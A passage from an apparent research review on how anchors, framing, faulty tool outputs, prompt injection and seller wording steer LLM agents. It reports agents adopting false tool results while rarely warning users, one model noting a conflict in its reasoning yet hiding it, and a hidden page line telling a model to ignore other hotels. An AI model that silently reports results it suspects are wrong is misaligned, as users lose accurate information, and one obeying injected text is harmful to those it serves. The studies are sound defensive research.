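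Irrelevant numbers had much less effect than related ones on the stronger models. For GPT-4o, 36.7% of the questions with a related anchor counted as anchored, but only 12.8% of those with an irrelevant one. For Qwen3-235B, which reasons before it answers, the figures were 33.3% and 5.0%. Llama 3.2 1B showed the opposite pattern, with 47.7% for related anchors and 67.5% for irrelevant ones.

The test for irrelevant numbers is also lenient. It compares answers with and without the slot machine sentence, and counts a question if they differ significantly and by more than 20% on average. The difference can go in either direction, so a question counts even if the model's estimates move away from 114. Two random answers to the same question can also differ by 20% without any anchor. The results therefore show that an irrelevant sentence changed some estimates, but not always that the estimates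 moved toward the number in it.

The difference between the two kinds of anchor matters for tools. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may well have chosen a plausible figure, so moving an estimate towards it isn't necessarily a mistake. A number from a slot machine gives no such reason to move. A stray "Average price: €240" at the end of a hotel search seems closer to the fjord question, because it has the right unit and looks as if it belongs there. If so, the results for related anchors are the better guide to its effect.

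Jev allows a direct comparison with people. Imperatrice and colleagues gave it a shoplifting case, preceded by a line stating the sum of two dice, and asked for a prison sentence on a scale from three to nine months. Changing the sum from 3 to 9 raised the average sentence from 6.25 to 6.55 months. In the human experiment that inspired this test, where subjects threw the dice themselves, the average rose from 5.28 to 7.81. Dividing each increase by 6, the difference between the two sums, gives an index of about 0.05 for Jev and 0.42 for people (using averages instead of medians). Jev's sentences also fell slightly as the sum went from 2 to 4, so the relationship wasn't consistently upward. But with 500 runs for each sum, the experiment was large enough to detect this small effect reliably.

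### Tracing the number's contribution

These experiments compare answers, but a number can also change the probability a model assigns to answers it doesn't give. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% for questions based on the wheel-of-fortune experiment. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical shift across six models was 7.17 percentage points, an index of about 0.13. The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, were small and old even in 2025, and the human experiment used a different question, so this doesn't show that models in general are harder to anchor than people.

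Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the anchor itself contributed. He divided each prompt into four parts: an opening sentence, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor number. For each of the eight ways to include or omit the other three parts, he calculated how much adding the number changed the log probability of an answer, then averaged the changes. This average is called a Banzhaf value, after a method for measuring the power of voters.

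The two measures often disagreed. In GPT-Neo 125M, a higher anchor usually raised the estimate but lowered the measured contribution of the number. This can happen because the contribution is an average over all 101 possible answers, so it mostly reflects whether the number makes percentages in general more likely. An anchor could make every percentage twice as likely without changing the estimate. Explaining the estimate would require comparing the number's contribution to high answers with its contribution to low ones.

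### When the number is an opening offer

In a negotiation, the other side has a reason to choose a misleading number. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models negotiate over 161 items from online classified ads. In one condition, they instructed the seller to open with a price above its target. The buyer's result is

buyer's utility = (maximum price − agreed price) / (maximum price − target price)

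A utility of 1 means the buyer got its target price, and a negative utility means it paid more than its maximum. The researchers set this maximum only for scoring and did not tell the buyer what it was.

In one example, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. The scoring rule puts the buyer's maximum at $2,244. Without special instructions, the seller opened at $2,550 and the two GPT-4o agents settled on $2,150, which gave the buyer a utility of (2,244 − 2,150) / 714 = 0.13. With the anchoring instruction, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled on $2,450, which gave the buyer a utility of −0.29.

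The buyer's average utility also fell, from −0.04 to −0.41 for GPT-4o and from 0.42 to −0.21 for Llama 3. Warning the buyer about the seller's tactic recovered only part of the loss, raising utility to −0.35 for GPT-4o and −0.02 for Llama 3. Among the reasoning models, QwQ lost less than its base model even without a warning, but o1 lost less than GPT-4o only when warned.

Anchoring probably does not explain the whole loss. In the apartment example, the opening offer rose by $200 and the agreed price by $300, but an anchor normally moves an estimate by less than the anchor itself changes. The instruction may also have made the seller concede less, and a buyer facing a tougher seller pays more even without misjudging anything. Takenami and colleagues could separate the two effects by using a seller with a fixed schedule of concessions and varying only its first offer.

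In 32 of 50 GPT-4o negotiations that Takenami and colleagues examined closely, the buyer reported higher satisfaction after the high opening offer, although it generally paid more. They suggest that the buyer treats a large concession from an inflated price as a success, as people sometimes do. A company that asked its purchasing agent whether a negotiation had gone well could therefore get a misleading answer.

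### Where the effect appears inside a model

A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Researchers can use activation patching to find out which activations contribute to an effect. They run the model on two versions of a prompt and save the activations from the first. Then they run the second version again, but replace one activation with its saved counterpart. If this moves the answer towards the first version's answer, that activation contributes to the difference between the two answers.

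Huang and colleagues did this for ten questions on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The activations of the anchor and of the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, so the paper describes anchoring as a shallow effect. But models also pass information from one word to another, so the number's own activations could stop mattering once the model has copied the information it needs to the position where the answer forms. The result shows where the number enters the calculation, though the estimate may change in later layers.

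Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for a whole route instead of single activations. Their method, circuit localization, treats a model as a network of components and searches for a small set of connections that can reproduce an effect. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine possible answers, including the correct number and both anchors. Before each question came a slot machine sentence with either an anchor or a row of X's of the same length. They then measured

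m = score of the correct answer − score of the anchor answer

Anchors lowered m in all four models the researchers tested. To check a candidate set of connections or components, they kept its activations from the run with X's and replaced all others with those from the anchored run. If m returned to its unanchored value, the set accounted for the effect. Averaged over different set sizes, the best method for finding connections recovered 92% to 97% of the change in m, while the methods for finding components recovered 36% to 71%. Looking for a single "biased part" of the model is therefore unlikely to succeed.

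In the two Llama models, most of the important connections started in the earlier layers, which fits Huang and colleagues' result for one of the same models. In the two Qwen models they started in the middle and later layers, so the early location isn't common to all models that show anchoring. High and low anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections.

The connections that carry an anchor's effect can change when a developer trains a model to follow instructions. For low anchors in Qwen2.5 7B, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the change in m, while the top 5% from the instruction-trained version recovered only 29%. Anyone who repaired these connections in one version would have to check the repair again after further training.

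For framing, Hwang and colleagues found the clearest internal differences in the middle and final layers, and used them to design a method for making decisions more stable. They examined the point where the model is about to give its decision, while Huang and colleagues examined the anchor words, so comparing the layers they found doesn't show that framing acts later than anchoring.

### When the words come from a tool

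An agent might give a number or phrase more weight in a tool's output than in a prompt, because tools usually return relevant data, or less weight, because the output contains many other facts. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested framed text in tools directly, but measured the agents' self-reports, not their decisions about a product or a fact.

Szeider asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data to a tool that rejected every attempt with a new error. With each tool call, the models also had to rate their current state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). A second tool supposedly cleared "accumulated state" and returned the system to a neutral baseline, but it did nothing. After an agent called it, the rating fell by 1.17 points on average. A neutral tool that reported the system status produced smaller drops in all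 four models. None of the 200 runs succeeded, so the lower ratings did not reflect progress.

The framing also seems to have changed what some agents did. Grok 4 made 32.2% of its calls to the reset tool and 10.0% to the neutral one. GPT-5.1 used both about equally often.

The drop could come from the description that the agent reads before calling the tool or from the tool's output. Szeider tested them separately. The soothing description with a plainer output lowered the rating by 1.29 points on average, about as much as the two soothing texts together. The table shows the results for the soothing output with a plainer description, next to those for the neutral tool.

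| Model | Soothing output only | Neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.61 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −0.63 | −0.57 |

The output seems to have affected Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not GPT-5.1, and Grok 4's drop is barely larger than with the neutral tool. The plainer description still included the promise of "a fresh start", so it may account for some of the effect in this condition. The agents also chose when to call each tool. If they tended to reset when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings would probably have fallen anyway. The neutral tool controls for this only partly, because Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it just 10 and 11 times.

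Szeider then told the agents to base their ratings only on whether their submissions succeeded and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. The ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still fell after a reset. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the reset tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

The result matters even if these ratings don't correspond to any feeling. Suppose a company's software calls in a human when an agent reports that it is stuck. A tool that returns "System returned to baseline" could lower the agent's rating and delay that call, while the agent keeps submitting data that the other tool will never accept.

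## What do agents do when a tool's report is incomplete or wrong?

The Pilsudski Institute in New York uses a research assistant for a digitised archive of 17,807 documents. The assistant's search for documents from 1920 printed "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched. The tool fetched at most 20 documents, and 90 different years had more than 20 matches, so the problem was not limited to 1920. Jeffries found several misleading formatters in this system, although the tools behind them worked correctly.

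### Four kinds of defect in one archive

Jeffries calls the 1920 search a completeness defect and describes three other kinds. In a scope defect, the report overstates how much the tool examined. One tool for searching inside a document read only the first million characters of each field, but when it found nothing, it printed "Searched the FULL text". Fourteen documents had a transcript longer than the limit, and in seven of them at least one word appeared only in the unread part. In one search that Jeffries reproduced, the word began 72 characters past the limit.

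In an uncertainty defect, the tool presents a guess as a fact. The same tool estimated a match's page number from its position in the text, so it placed a match halfway through a 14-page document on page 8. An early draft of the formatter printed that page number without calling it an estimate. A code review caught the mistake before release, and Jeffries recreated it for the experiment.

Provenance defects hide where information came from. The archive numbered its documents and page scans separately, using plain integers for both. All but two document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. An agent that looked up a scan with a document number therefore got the wrong scan instead of an error message. This happened in real use, when an agent gave a reference that looked valid but pointed to the wrong item.

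Repairing these defects adds facts, as with the shortened hotel header, so the experiment measured how often agents claimed more than the evidence supported.

Jeffries took 40 tool calls with known correct answers, ten for each kind of defect. For each call, Jeffries wrote a "warped" version of the result with the defect and a "clear" version that stated the missing facts. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each answered the user's question five times from each version, for a total of 1,200 runs. Before the final experiment, Jeffries listed the claims that would count as errors in each case. Two models graded the answers, and a human settled their disagreements. Jeffries used eight of the cases only to refine the grading, which left 120 answers for each kind of defect in each version.

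In a separate test, three models acted as checkers. Each received the tool output and a false answer that Jeffries had written, and judged whether the output supported the answer. They judged ten false answers of each kind under both wordings.

| Defect | Agents' answers with an unsupported claim, warped | Same, clear | Checkers that accepted a false answer, warped | Same, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
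| Scope | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Completeness | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Provenance | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The drops for agents are 92, 62, 80 and 6 percentage points. The completeness figure starts lower because the grading rules counted an error only if an agent said the archive held 20 documents, and not if it wrote that "the search found 20 documents". The rule is fair to the agent, but a user who reads that the search found 20 documents will probably still believe, wrongly, that the archive holds 20.

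Agents still made errors under the clear wording. In the uncertainty cases, the clear line marked page 8 as an estimate but also gave a second page number, 149, which counts pages in a larger unit of the archive and is based on the same guess. Agents sometimes treated 149 as certain. In the provenance cases, the user wanted a scan number, but the output contained only a document number. Only 7 of 120 answers under the clear wording said that the output had no scan number. Most of the rest offered the document number, even though the formatter had put "doc:" in front of it. Jeffries concludes that labels aren't enough for identifiers and that the software has to reject a number of the wrong type.

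### Why a second model does not catch the error

In the first three families, the change of wording reversed all 90 of the checkers' verdicts. A checker that reads the same text as the agent lacks the same information, so it confirms the mistake. The checkers did little better with the agents' own errors, accepting 92% to 95% of the overclaims in the first three families and half of those about identifiers.

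Jeffries then tested what a checker needs to catch such errors, using 46 false answers that agents had written under the warped scope and completeness wordings. Two checkers judged each answer, giving 92 verdicts per condition.

| Question to the checker | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% accepted | 61% accepted |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% accepted | 0% accepted |

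Asking the checkers a better question didn't help unless they also had the facts, and giving them the facts alone helped only partly. The 61% doesn't mean that the checkers were careless, because an output that reads "Found 20 document(s)" arguably supports the claim "The archive holds 20 documents", even for someone who knows the claim is false. Many automatic checks of AI answers test only whether the supplied text supports each claim. They can catch claims that an agent invents, but they will pass any error that the formatter introduced.

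### Did the facts help, or the instructions?

The study's most important limitation is that the clear wording gave the agent instructions as well as facts. In one scope case, the warped text included "You may tell the user the term does not appear", while the clear text included "do NOT tell the user it is absent". Part of the 92-point drop may therefore come from replacing permission to make a false claim with an order not to make it. The clear text in the uncertainty example also included an instruction to verify the page before citing it.

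In the provenance example, the clear version added a label but no instruction, and provenance is where clearer wording barely helped. We would expect that if most of the benefit came from the instructions. But the provenance questions also differed from the others because the output didn't contain what the user had asked for, and agents may find it harder to say so than to add a qualification. Jeffries says the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A third version with the facts and no instructions would separate them.

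The facts very likely have some effect on their own. In the 1920 example, the clear header gives the total as 4,772, which contradicts an answer of 20 regardless of the rest of the text.

The error rates also don't measure how common such defects are, because Jeffries deliberately chose cases known to go wrong, all from one system. Each agent got a single output and had to answer at once, whereas the agents in the archive's real system can search again and have instructions that include warnings about some of these problems.

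The chance to search again may not help much. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) examined the logs of programming agents whose tools split long responses into chunks, and found that the agents never asked for the second chunk and went straight to their next step. Long tasks regularly include cut outputs. In *TurnCost* (2026), only 0.92% of 56,164 tool outputs contained a marker showing that the tool had cut them, but 367 of the 600 runs contained at least one. A header that shows the output was cut can stop an agent from calling a list complete, but the agent may still not fetch the rest. The most useful items should therefore come first, even when the output has such a header.

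### Finding such defects in other systems

Jeffries reduces the repairs to four disclosures:

- what the tool actually searched, including any limit that left material unread
- whether the tool cut the list, or else the true total
- whether each calculated value is an estimate or confirmed
- which numbering system each identifier belongs to

The paper also includes a prompt that a programmer can use to have an ordinary coding agent list every place where a tool's result becomes text for a model and compare the text with what the code did. For each mismatch, the agent must cite the line of code and explain what a reader would wrongly conclude, without fixing anything.

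Jeffries ran the prompt with two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on an old version of the archive's software. Each found both defects that were still live at the time. Together they reported twelve others, including one that made a search tool silently drop two of its five results. This test was easy because the people who wrote the prompt already knew what was wrong with the system, so the results on other people's software are more convincing. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, running the prompt revealed a tool that reported a message as not found if it was older than the history the tool had checked. A maintainer accepted the fix. In Hermes, another open-source agent, it revealed a file search that cut matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut.

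We can't tell from two successes how many defects the prompt misses or how many false alarms it raises. But it is easy to try, and it makes the agent look for the problem in the code, where the missing facts are.

### When the agent reads a different copy

An agent can also go wrong when the tool's report is complete. Many systems save a long output to a file and give the agent only a table of contents, so that it can open the parts it needs. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects accuracy. Agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. In one condition, the simulator's report appeared directly in the agent's context, cut only if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In the other, the agent got a table of contents and could read any lines of the report.

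With the table of contents, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2. It changed by less than one point for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The cause was a second file, which an agent can ask the simulator to create and which lists selected values with more digits than the report does. In one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. The answer options included 2.750 and 2.751. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

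Zhang and colleagues looked at cases where a model saw a number that rounds to the right option but truncates to a wrong one. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong one in 26 of 35 cases, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35. The three GPT models left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

PHREEQC always gives the same result for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could find where the agents went wrong by repeating all 11,007 simulations the agents had run. For each attempt, they checked whether the agent computed the right value, if so, whether it saw that value, and if it did, whether it chose the matching option. GPT-5.2 computed the right value about equally often with the report in context (65.0% of runs) and with the table of contents (62.5%). When it had seen the value, it answered correctly 95.3% of the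 time with the report but 82.4% with the table of contents.

In a stricter test on 131 numerical questions, GPT-5.2 was stopped right after its first successful simulation, then continued from that point once with the report in context and once with the table of contents. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents. The simulation was identical in both cases, so only the way the result was delivered can explain the difference.

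Final accuracy can hide this failure, as it did for GPT-5.4. The model often fell into the trap, but in that condition it also computed the right value more often, and the two differences roughly cancelled out.

Zhang and colleagues solved most of the problem by telling the agents that the report was authoritative and that their own files could mislead them. The agents then almost always opened the report. GPT-5.2 returned to its earlier accuracy, GPT-5.4 scored about eight points higher than it had in either condition, and GPT-5.1 recovered part of its loss. Telling the agents to round correctly did not help, and they still truncated in about seven of ten trap cases. As in Li and colleagues' experiment with lists of orders, a concrete instruction about what to read worked well. Putting the report back into the context whenever it fitted worked about as well and needed no instruction.

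A slip in the last digit matters unusually much on these questions, whereas most people who want a pH would accept 2.75. In a version without answer options, GPT-5.4 still skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions, but its answers were acceptable nearly as often as when it read the report. Truncation also explains only about a fifth of GPT-5.1's loss. In some of its other errors, GPT-5.1 answered from its own file even though the file contained a different quantity from the one the question asked for, which is a worse mistake than a wrong last digit.

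### How readily agents accept a false result

In the archive experiment, changing a sentence or two reversed most of the answers. A few words can do this only if agents generally take tool outputs at face value. Researchers can test whether they do by making tools return false results. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early attempt, had models solve arithmetic problems with a broken calculator that gave no error message.

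Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, did this on a larger scale with 14 models and three kinds of tools. For web search, they rewrote real search results to give a plausible wrong answer, such as the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz as the current one, and excluded any result that still contained the right answer. For delegated reading, the agent saw only another model's summary of a document, and one of the summary's main claims was false. For example, a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer said that the model relies on convolution instead of attention.

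The third tool ran code for arithmetic problems. Yang and colleagues made every printed number wrong by between 1% and 100%, and in half of the problems they also reversed its sign. For example, the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 is 7.047, but with a 10% upward error the tool would print 7.751. The error stayed the same throughout a problem, so running the code again would have produced the same wrong number. An agent that suspected the tool could still have checked it by printing a number it already knew. With the same 10% error, a program written to print 2 would have printed 2.2.

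The table shows the adoption rate for each tool, averaged over the models. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | False results adopted | False results adopted where the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Delegated reading | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

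All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the false search results. Larger and newer models also adopt false answers. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so in 49% to 59% of the searches that returned one. When they had just answered the question correctly without searching, the rate was 33% to 40%.

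Errors can also accumulate. In tasks where six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, accuracy was above 98% when the tools gave correct results and between 20% and 26% when both gave false ones.

### When it makes sense to believe the tool

A model has good reason to trust a search engine over its memory. Six of the models answered about 53% of the search questions correctly from memory and 94% with accurate search results. A model that ignored its tools whenever they contradicted its memory would do much worse overall. It can't know which of its memories are right, so a sensible policy will sometimes override correct answers. When the search results in this experiment were wrong, none of them supported the right answer.

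The agents adopted false results less often when the results were implausible or easy to check. They adopted false code results 56% of the time when the results had the right sign and 15% of the time when the sign was reversed. They adopted 13% of the false results for addition, which a model can easily check for itself, and 57% of those for logarithms. When the search results gave an absurd answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the adoption rate fell to 12.6%.

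This defence can't explain why the models so rarely warn the user. Qwen3-30B, in its reasoning mode, adopted a false code result in 355 runs. Its reasoning mentioned some conflict in 88% of them and stated the correct value in 73%, but none of its final answers warned the user. Some of the conflicts concerned only rounding or formatting, but a model that has written down the right number and then reports a different one should disclose the disagreement. Across all models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false search or code result included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which gave a warning in about half of its answers that adopted a false search result, the figure was 1.5%. The remedies that Yang and colleagues tried, from prompts that ask for verification to further training, only partly solved the problem.

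Agents may be less likely to accept errors that arise naturally. In *ToolGate* (2026), agents answered questions about images using tools that were sometimes wrong. When an agent's answer was right before the tool call and the tool's output was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). However, the agents could still look at the image, which gave them direct evidence against the false output.

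### Does it matter that a tool returned it?

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same kind of false content in other ways. In one condition, the user supplied it in the prompt. In another, the prompt included it under the heading "Context".

| False content | Adopted from a tool | Adopted from the user | Adopted under "Context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
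| Summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code results | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The source of a code result seems to strongly affect whether a model accepts it. A model that can do the calculation itself nearly always ignores a wrong number from the user, but it often accepts one from a tool. The source made little difference for search results and summaries, perhaps because the models had no equally good way to check a fact.

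The source probably doesn't explain the whole gap for code, because the instructions also differed. The prompt in the tool condition told the model to use the tool to solve the problem, which the model may have taken to mean that it should report the tool's number even if the number looked wrong. The search and summary prompts only mentioned that a tool was available, which could be why those tools show no similar gap. The study's no-tool prompt for arithmetic told the model to solve the problem itself. Yang and colleagues used the no-tool prompt when the user supplied search results, and if they did the same for code, the two conditions had nearly opposite instructions. The agent had also written the code that produced the tool's number, while the user's number came with no explanation of how it was calculated.

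A cleaner test would give the model the same instructions and the same tool in every condition, and vary only who reports the number. Until someone runs that test, the comparison is best treated as a reason not to assume that results from prompts, including most results on framing and anchoring, also hold for tool outputs.

### Why another study found that agents recover

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports much more reassuring results. It took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question that required combining several facts, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue from there with unaltered tools. Across 3,175 such runs with three models and six kinds of false or missing evidence, the agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that were judged. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71%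 to 78% of the time.

GPT-4.1 is older than most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, so better models can't explain the difference. The main reason is probably that only one output was false, so an agent could find the truth by searching again. In the other study, every relevant result was false however long the agent searched. Zhu and colleagues' test of research agents supports this explanation, since planted documents did far more damage when they arrived just before the agent began to write.

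*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly with accurate tool outputs, so the agent was known to be capable of finding the answer. The paper tested six kinds of false output. Agents often noticed when an output was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually did not notice wrong evidence that was fluently written, which is the kind that Yang and colleagues used throughout. An average over all six kinds therefore overstates how often agents notice a plausible falsehood.

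To measure how much each difference contributes, researchers would have to keep the questions and models fixed and vary only whether later tool calls return accurate results. The design of *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) suits this, because it holds the prompt, the available actions and the number of steps constant and changes only what the tools return.

In both studies, agents rarely told the user about a fault. In 54.8% of the judged runs in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. It may not have detected the error. Later results may have outweighed the false one, in which case the agent recovers only if accurate evidence keeps arriving.

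Repeating a call does not expose a faulty formatter, however, because the formatter makes the same omission every time. An agent that repeats the 1920 search will read "Found 20 document(s)" again. Its best clue would be a pattern across searches, since a tool that finds exactly 20 documents in searches for several different years probably has a limit of 20. Jeffries gave each agent only one output, so nobody knows yet whether agents would notice this pattern.

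## Can sellers and tool providers steer agents on purpose?

A hotel that wants more bookings from agents can rewrite its description to mention the nine-minute walk from the station, which is ordinary optimisation. Its booking page can add a €15 breakfast to the basket by default, which is deceptive design, often called a dark pattern. The hotel can also hide a line in the page that tells the model to ignore all other hotels. This is prompt injection, an attempt to give the model commands through text that it should treat as data.

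A filter that looks for commands will not find optimisation, deceptive design or false claims planted in search results, because none of them needs a command. Frey and Ethayarajh distinguish prompt injection, which acts on the model and can deprive it of options, from mecha-nudges, which change only the environment and leave every option open.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) defines a dark pattern as an intentional, deceptive part of the interface. Advertising also tries to change behaviour, but law and convention restrict how far it may deceive. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, a false "best seller" line in an otherwise honest listing is deceptive but looks exactly like advertising.

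### Rewriting a product listing

Allouah and colleagues tested ordinary optimisation of product descriptions in their mock shop, ACES. In each of eight product categories, a buying agent first made 200 purchases from a page of eight products whose positions changed every time. The researchers then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. They asked another model, such as GPT-4.1, to make the product's description more appealing to the buyer without inventing features, and gave it a screenshot, the product's features and its competitors' market shares. The buying agent then went through the same 200 pages with the new description.

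The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 points with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the change was statistically significant in only six of the 24 combinations of category and buyer, where the gains ranged from 9 to 24 points.

The six successes account for almost all of the average gain. With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a mousepad gained 21.8 points and an office lamp 16.3. If all eight categories count equally, these two products contribute 4.8 of the 5.6 points. With Claude Sonnet 4, the two successes contribute more than the whole average gain, so the other six products must have lost a little on average. A seller who tries this once will therefore probably see little or no change, but has a small chance of a large gain. Some of the other 18 rewrites may have helped slightly, because 200 purchases per version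 are probably too few to detect a gain of two or three points.

The model that rewrote the description had a list of the product's features, so it could have added a true and useful fact that the old description left out. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of such facts from the effect of more attractive wording, so a gain doesn't prove that the new wording manipulated the buyer.

### Are sellers already writing for machines?

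Frey and Ethayarajh looked for signs of this on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. Their formal definition of mecha-nudging builds on usable information (I), measured in bits. The seller controls the environment E, such as the listing, but not the buyer's characteristics U, such as a budget. Together these make up X. The seller looks for a transformation τ that changes only E and solves this problem:

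maximise I_M(τ(X) → Y_M)

subject to I_H(τ(X) → Y_H) ≥ I_H(X → Y_H) − ε

M stands for machines and H for humans, Y_M and Y_H are the decisions the seller wants from each, and ε is the loss of human-usable information the seller will tolerate. The seller's goal is a listing that gives machines as much information as possible about the desired decision while remaining almost as informative to people as before.

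Nobody can observe what millions of sellers want, so for real listings Frey and Ethayarajh replace the desired decision with the one the machine actually makes. A change then counts as a realised mecha-nudge if it increases the machine-usable information about that decision and the condition on humans still holds. This is a much weaker condition than persuasion, because a word that makes an agent reject a product more predictably also meets it.

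The data covered over six million listings, including 1.06 million from before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. GPT-5-mini chose "select" or "pass" for each listing in the analysis. Frey and Ethayarajh then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict that choice with and without the text of the listing. The information in one listing is

information = log₂(probability of the actual choice with the text) − log₂(probability without it)

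They balanced the sample so that the probability without the text was about 50%. If the text raises the probability to 80%, the listing contains log₂(0.8) − log₂(0.5) = 0.68 bits. A listing can contain at most 1 bit.

Listings from before ChatGPT averaged 0.645 bits, and later ones averaged 0.143 bits more, which is 40% of the possible increase. That is the same as raising the probability of the actual choice from 78% to 86% on every listing.

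Frey and Ethayarajh ruled out several simple explanations. When GPT-5-mini reworded old listings without changing the facts, the information rose by only 0.019 bits, so machine-written prose alone doesn't explain the difference. Descriptions of medicines, which follow standard templates, showed no change over the same period. For human readers, the later listings contained 0.015 fewer bits of usable information, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

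Frey and Ethayarajh stress that the data are observational. All the listings come from a November 2025 snapshot, so the old ones have survived for at least three years and may differ from the new ones in ways that the controls for price, ratings and reviews don't capture. The timing also only partly fits the idea that sellers were adapting to agents. Machine-usable information jumped in the first half-year after ChatGPT's release, when ChatGPT could not yet browse live listings. It then declined, and rose again after ChatGPT Search appeared in October 2024. The later rise fits the idea, but the early jump is harder to explain. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers made an effort at first and gave up when it brought no reward.

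The evidence that mecha-nudging increases sales is also weak. Among later listings that GPT-5-mini selected, one additional bit was associated with 82% more reviews, a rough proxy for sales. The figure fell to 15.5% after controlling for the seller and the listing's age, so most of it reflects differences between sellers. Enthusiastic wording doesn't seem to be how mecha-nudging works, since many positive words made the model's choice less predictable.

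### Choosing a tool by its description

Agents also choose between tools, using descriptions written by the tools' providers. Many agents find tools in registries, which are public directories where providers post their own listings. A provider that charges per call earns more when agents pick its tool.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, measured how evenly seven models choose between tools that do the same job. They assembled ten groups of five equivalent tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Every request ran five times, with each tool at the top of the list once. The measure of bias is

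δ = ½ × sum of |share of picks for tool i − 1/K|

where K is the number of tools. It gives the fraction of picks that would have to move to make all the shares equal. If one weather service gets 60% of the picks and the other four get 10% each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4.

Blankenstein and colleagues calculated the same figure for positions in the list. A model that always picks the same tool scores 0.8 for tools and 0 for positions, while a model that always picks whichever tool is listed first scores 0 for tools and 0.8 for positions. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 for tools and between 0.17 and 0.50 for positions. Position mattered most in groups where no tool was a clear favourite.

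The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group moved about 34% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's picks to other tools. But the seven features studied explained less than 40% of the variation in popularity.

Some of the rest may come from training. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained the small model Qwen3-8B on text full of details about one language-detection tool, and the tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. That is a large increase, but still below an equal share of 20%. A provider whose documentation appears all over the web could benefit from this effect without trying.

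### When praise beats capability

Promotional wording had little consistent relation to a tool's popularity in Blankenstein and colleagues' data. But in *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) added praise to one of two otherwise comparable listings and found a strong effect. The praise contained no checkable claim, saying for example that the tool was world-class or that experts vouched for it. Four kinds of praise together raised the tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini.

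These results are compatible. Blankenstein and colleagues compared 50 existing tools that differed in many ways, so the effect of wording is hard to isolate. Wang changed only the praise and added a lot of it. Some single phrases had much less effect, so the mild advertising in an ordinary listing may do little.

Facts swayed GPT-5.4-nano no more than praise did. Adding a checkable specification to a listing, such as the resolution of a weather forecast in kilometres, made the model pick that listing 28 points more often, and adding a single superlative made it do so 31 points more often. List order had a larger effect than all the praise combined. When the two listings were identical, each model picked the first about 72 points more often than the second.

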